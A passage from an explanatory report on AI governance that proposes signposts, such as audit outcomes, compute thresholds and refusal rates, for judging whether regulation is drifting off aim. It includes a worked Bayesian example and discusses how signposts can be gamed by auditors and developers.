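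Mengesha and colleagues add that disagreement about whether anyone has crossed a threshold can block a joint response. Parties who haven't yet seen the data have less reason to argue about where the threshold should be.

Fines and staff numbers are poor signposts for whether governance is well aimed, because they are inputs. Since August 2026 the EU has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine suppliers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Both figures help measure capacity, but the regulators in all four scenarios could have had the same powers and number of staff.

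### A table of signposts

The warning levels below are suggestions, and other observers could reasonably choose different ones.

| Assumption (and what would break it) | Signpost | Data source | Warning level | Reading in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers can still compete (capture) | New entrants among the ten most capable developers | Capability rankings, licence registers | None in the three years after licensing begins, if there were some before | Too early: the three state frontier laws require no licence |
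| Audits reduce risk (compliance theatre) | Share of audits that make a developer change a product | Audit reports, checked by a second tester | Below 5%, while the second tester still finds faults | Too early in Illinois, where audits begin in 2028 |
| Outsiders can judge the checks (compliance theatre) | Share of key evidence that a company withholds from publication | Evaluators' statements on redactions | More than half in two assessments running | More than half in one, METR's November study of Anthropic |
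| The threshold covers the leading models (outdated proxy) | Share of the ten most capable models below it | Developers' disclosures | More than 20% | Unknown; most 2026 Claude models were below 10²⁶, according to Kaplan |
| Models below the threshold are safe (outdated proxy) | Serious incidents that the threshold leaves uncovered | Incident reports | One | One, according to McCandlish |
| Bans end when the evidence changes (precautionary freeze) | Renewals of a ban without new test results | Statutes and official reviews | Two in a row | New York's school pause is in its first year |
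| Safety powers serve safety (political control) | Extra refusals when a political request concerns the home government | Outside tests with English prompts | 30 percentage points | 62 points for four Chinese models |
| Effort follows the stated ranking of harms (any pattern) | Enforcement actions by type of harm | Regulators' registers | None in two years on the top-ranked harm, despite known violations | Too early for the EU's powers over general-purpose models |
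| Development stays within reach of the rules (displacement) | US share of the world's AI computing capacity | Epoch AI's data on chip imports | A fall of ten points in two years | 72% of the capacity added since 2022, according to Bogaart and colleagues |

The signpost for political control is well past its warning level, which is unsurprising because China's rules openly require political censorship. For the frontier laws, the most worrying reading comes from IT之家, which reports McCandlish as saying that a threshold based only on 10²⁶ operations left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. But the incident involved an OpenAI model, and McCandlish also said that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data. OpenAI or a regulator should confirm the claim before anyone treats the warning level as crossed.

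Some signposts can't be interpreted without a second measurement. A regulator may take no action against a harm because companies are obeying the rule, so the table includes only inaction despite known violations. Similarly, the American share of computing capacity could fall because another country has cheaper electricity. An observer would have to check whether the chips went to places with laxer rules, and whether the companies that moved had been subject to the stricter ones. The share would respond quickly, though, because additions to capacity have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, which means more than half of the capacity added since 2022 probably arrived in the past year.

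Better data may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI carries out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. These figures could reveal in-house progress that rules tied to public release would miss. Anthropic has published its own figures and wants outside evaluators to check them, but a signpost for the whole industry would need its competitors' figures too.

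### How far a sign should change an observer's mind

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a country's regulation is drifting towards the wrong aim. A certain sign appears in 60% of countries whose regulation is drifting and 20% of the others. Imagine 1,000 such countries.

| | Drifting | Not drifting | Probability of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| The sign appears | 180 | 140 | 56% |
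| A second, independent sign of equal strength also appears | 108 | 28 | 79% |

Evidence can also lower the probability. If the first sign doesn't appear, 120 drifting countries and 560 others remain, and the probability falls to about 18%. If it appears but an equally strong sign of good aim follows, the probability returns to 30%.

How far a sign raises the probability of drift depends on how much more often it appears in drifting countries than in others. If this sign appeared in 40% of the countries that weren't drifting, rather than 20%, it would raise the probability only to 39%. A large fining power might exist in 90% of both groups, and observing it would then leave the probability at 30%. Nobody has measured these frequencies for AI regulation, so observers have to estimate them and should try several values before drawing a firm conclusion.

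A second sign adds less evidence when it shares a cause with the first. Suppose that, once the first sign has appeared, the second follows in 80% of drifting countries and 60% of the others. The probability that a country is drifting then rises from 56% to 63%, rather than to the 79% it would reach if the signs were independent. For example, more efficient training makes it more likely that leading models fall below a threshold and that one of those models causes an incident. An observer who counted these as independent signs of a badly run regulator would be too confident.

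In the extreme case, a second sign only repeats the first. Kaplan's post, McCandlish's statement, a Chinese news article and a LessWrong discussion all report that most of the year's Claude models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. All four describe one company's disclosure, so they should count as one sign.

### When a signpost becomes a target

A signpost gets less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. If a ministry announces it will judge audits by the share that lead to product changes, auditors and developers can agree on trivial changes, such as rewording a warning message. This raises the share without making anyone safer.

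Manipulating a signpost does more damage than losing it. Suppose manipulation reduces the frequency of the warning sign in drifting countries from 60% to 20%, the same as elsewhere. The sign's absence is then no evidence about drift, so the probability of drift should stay at 30%. An observer who doesn't know about the manipulation will still lower it to 18%, and will be most reassured about the countries that manipulate the sign.

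Some measures are harder to manipulate than others. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a limit on how well models may predict text. They suggest that a developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary English badly and therefore look weaker than it is. But they think a concrete number like this is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and they would accept it as part of a larger set of limits.

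Observers can make signposts harder to manipulate by using several with different data sources, and by having a second tester recheck a random sample of audits. Dewar and colleagues advise that the organisation making a plan is often not the best one to monitor it. In the invented country with the stability office, the government controls the register of enforcement actions, so outside researchers who test chatbots' refusals would be a safer source of data.

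Signposts also need replacing as the world changes. Mengesha and colleagues describe 15 American emergency-planning scenarios from the mid-2000s, 12 of them about terrorism, that kept shaping the government's list of necessary capabilities long after the threats had changed. But regular revision makes it easier for officials to drop a signpost just as it reaches its warning level. To guard against this, they could set the revision dates years in advance and publish the old measure alongside the new one for a year or two.
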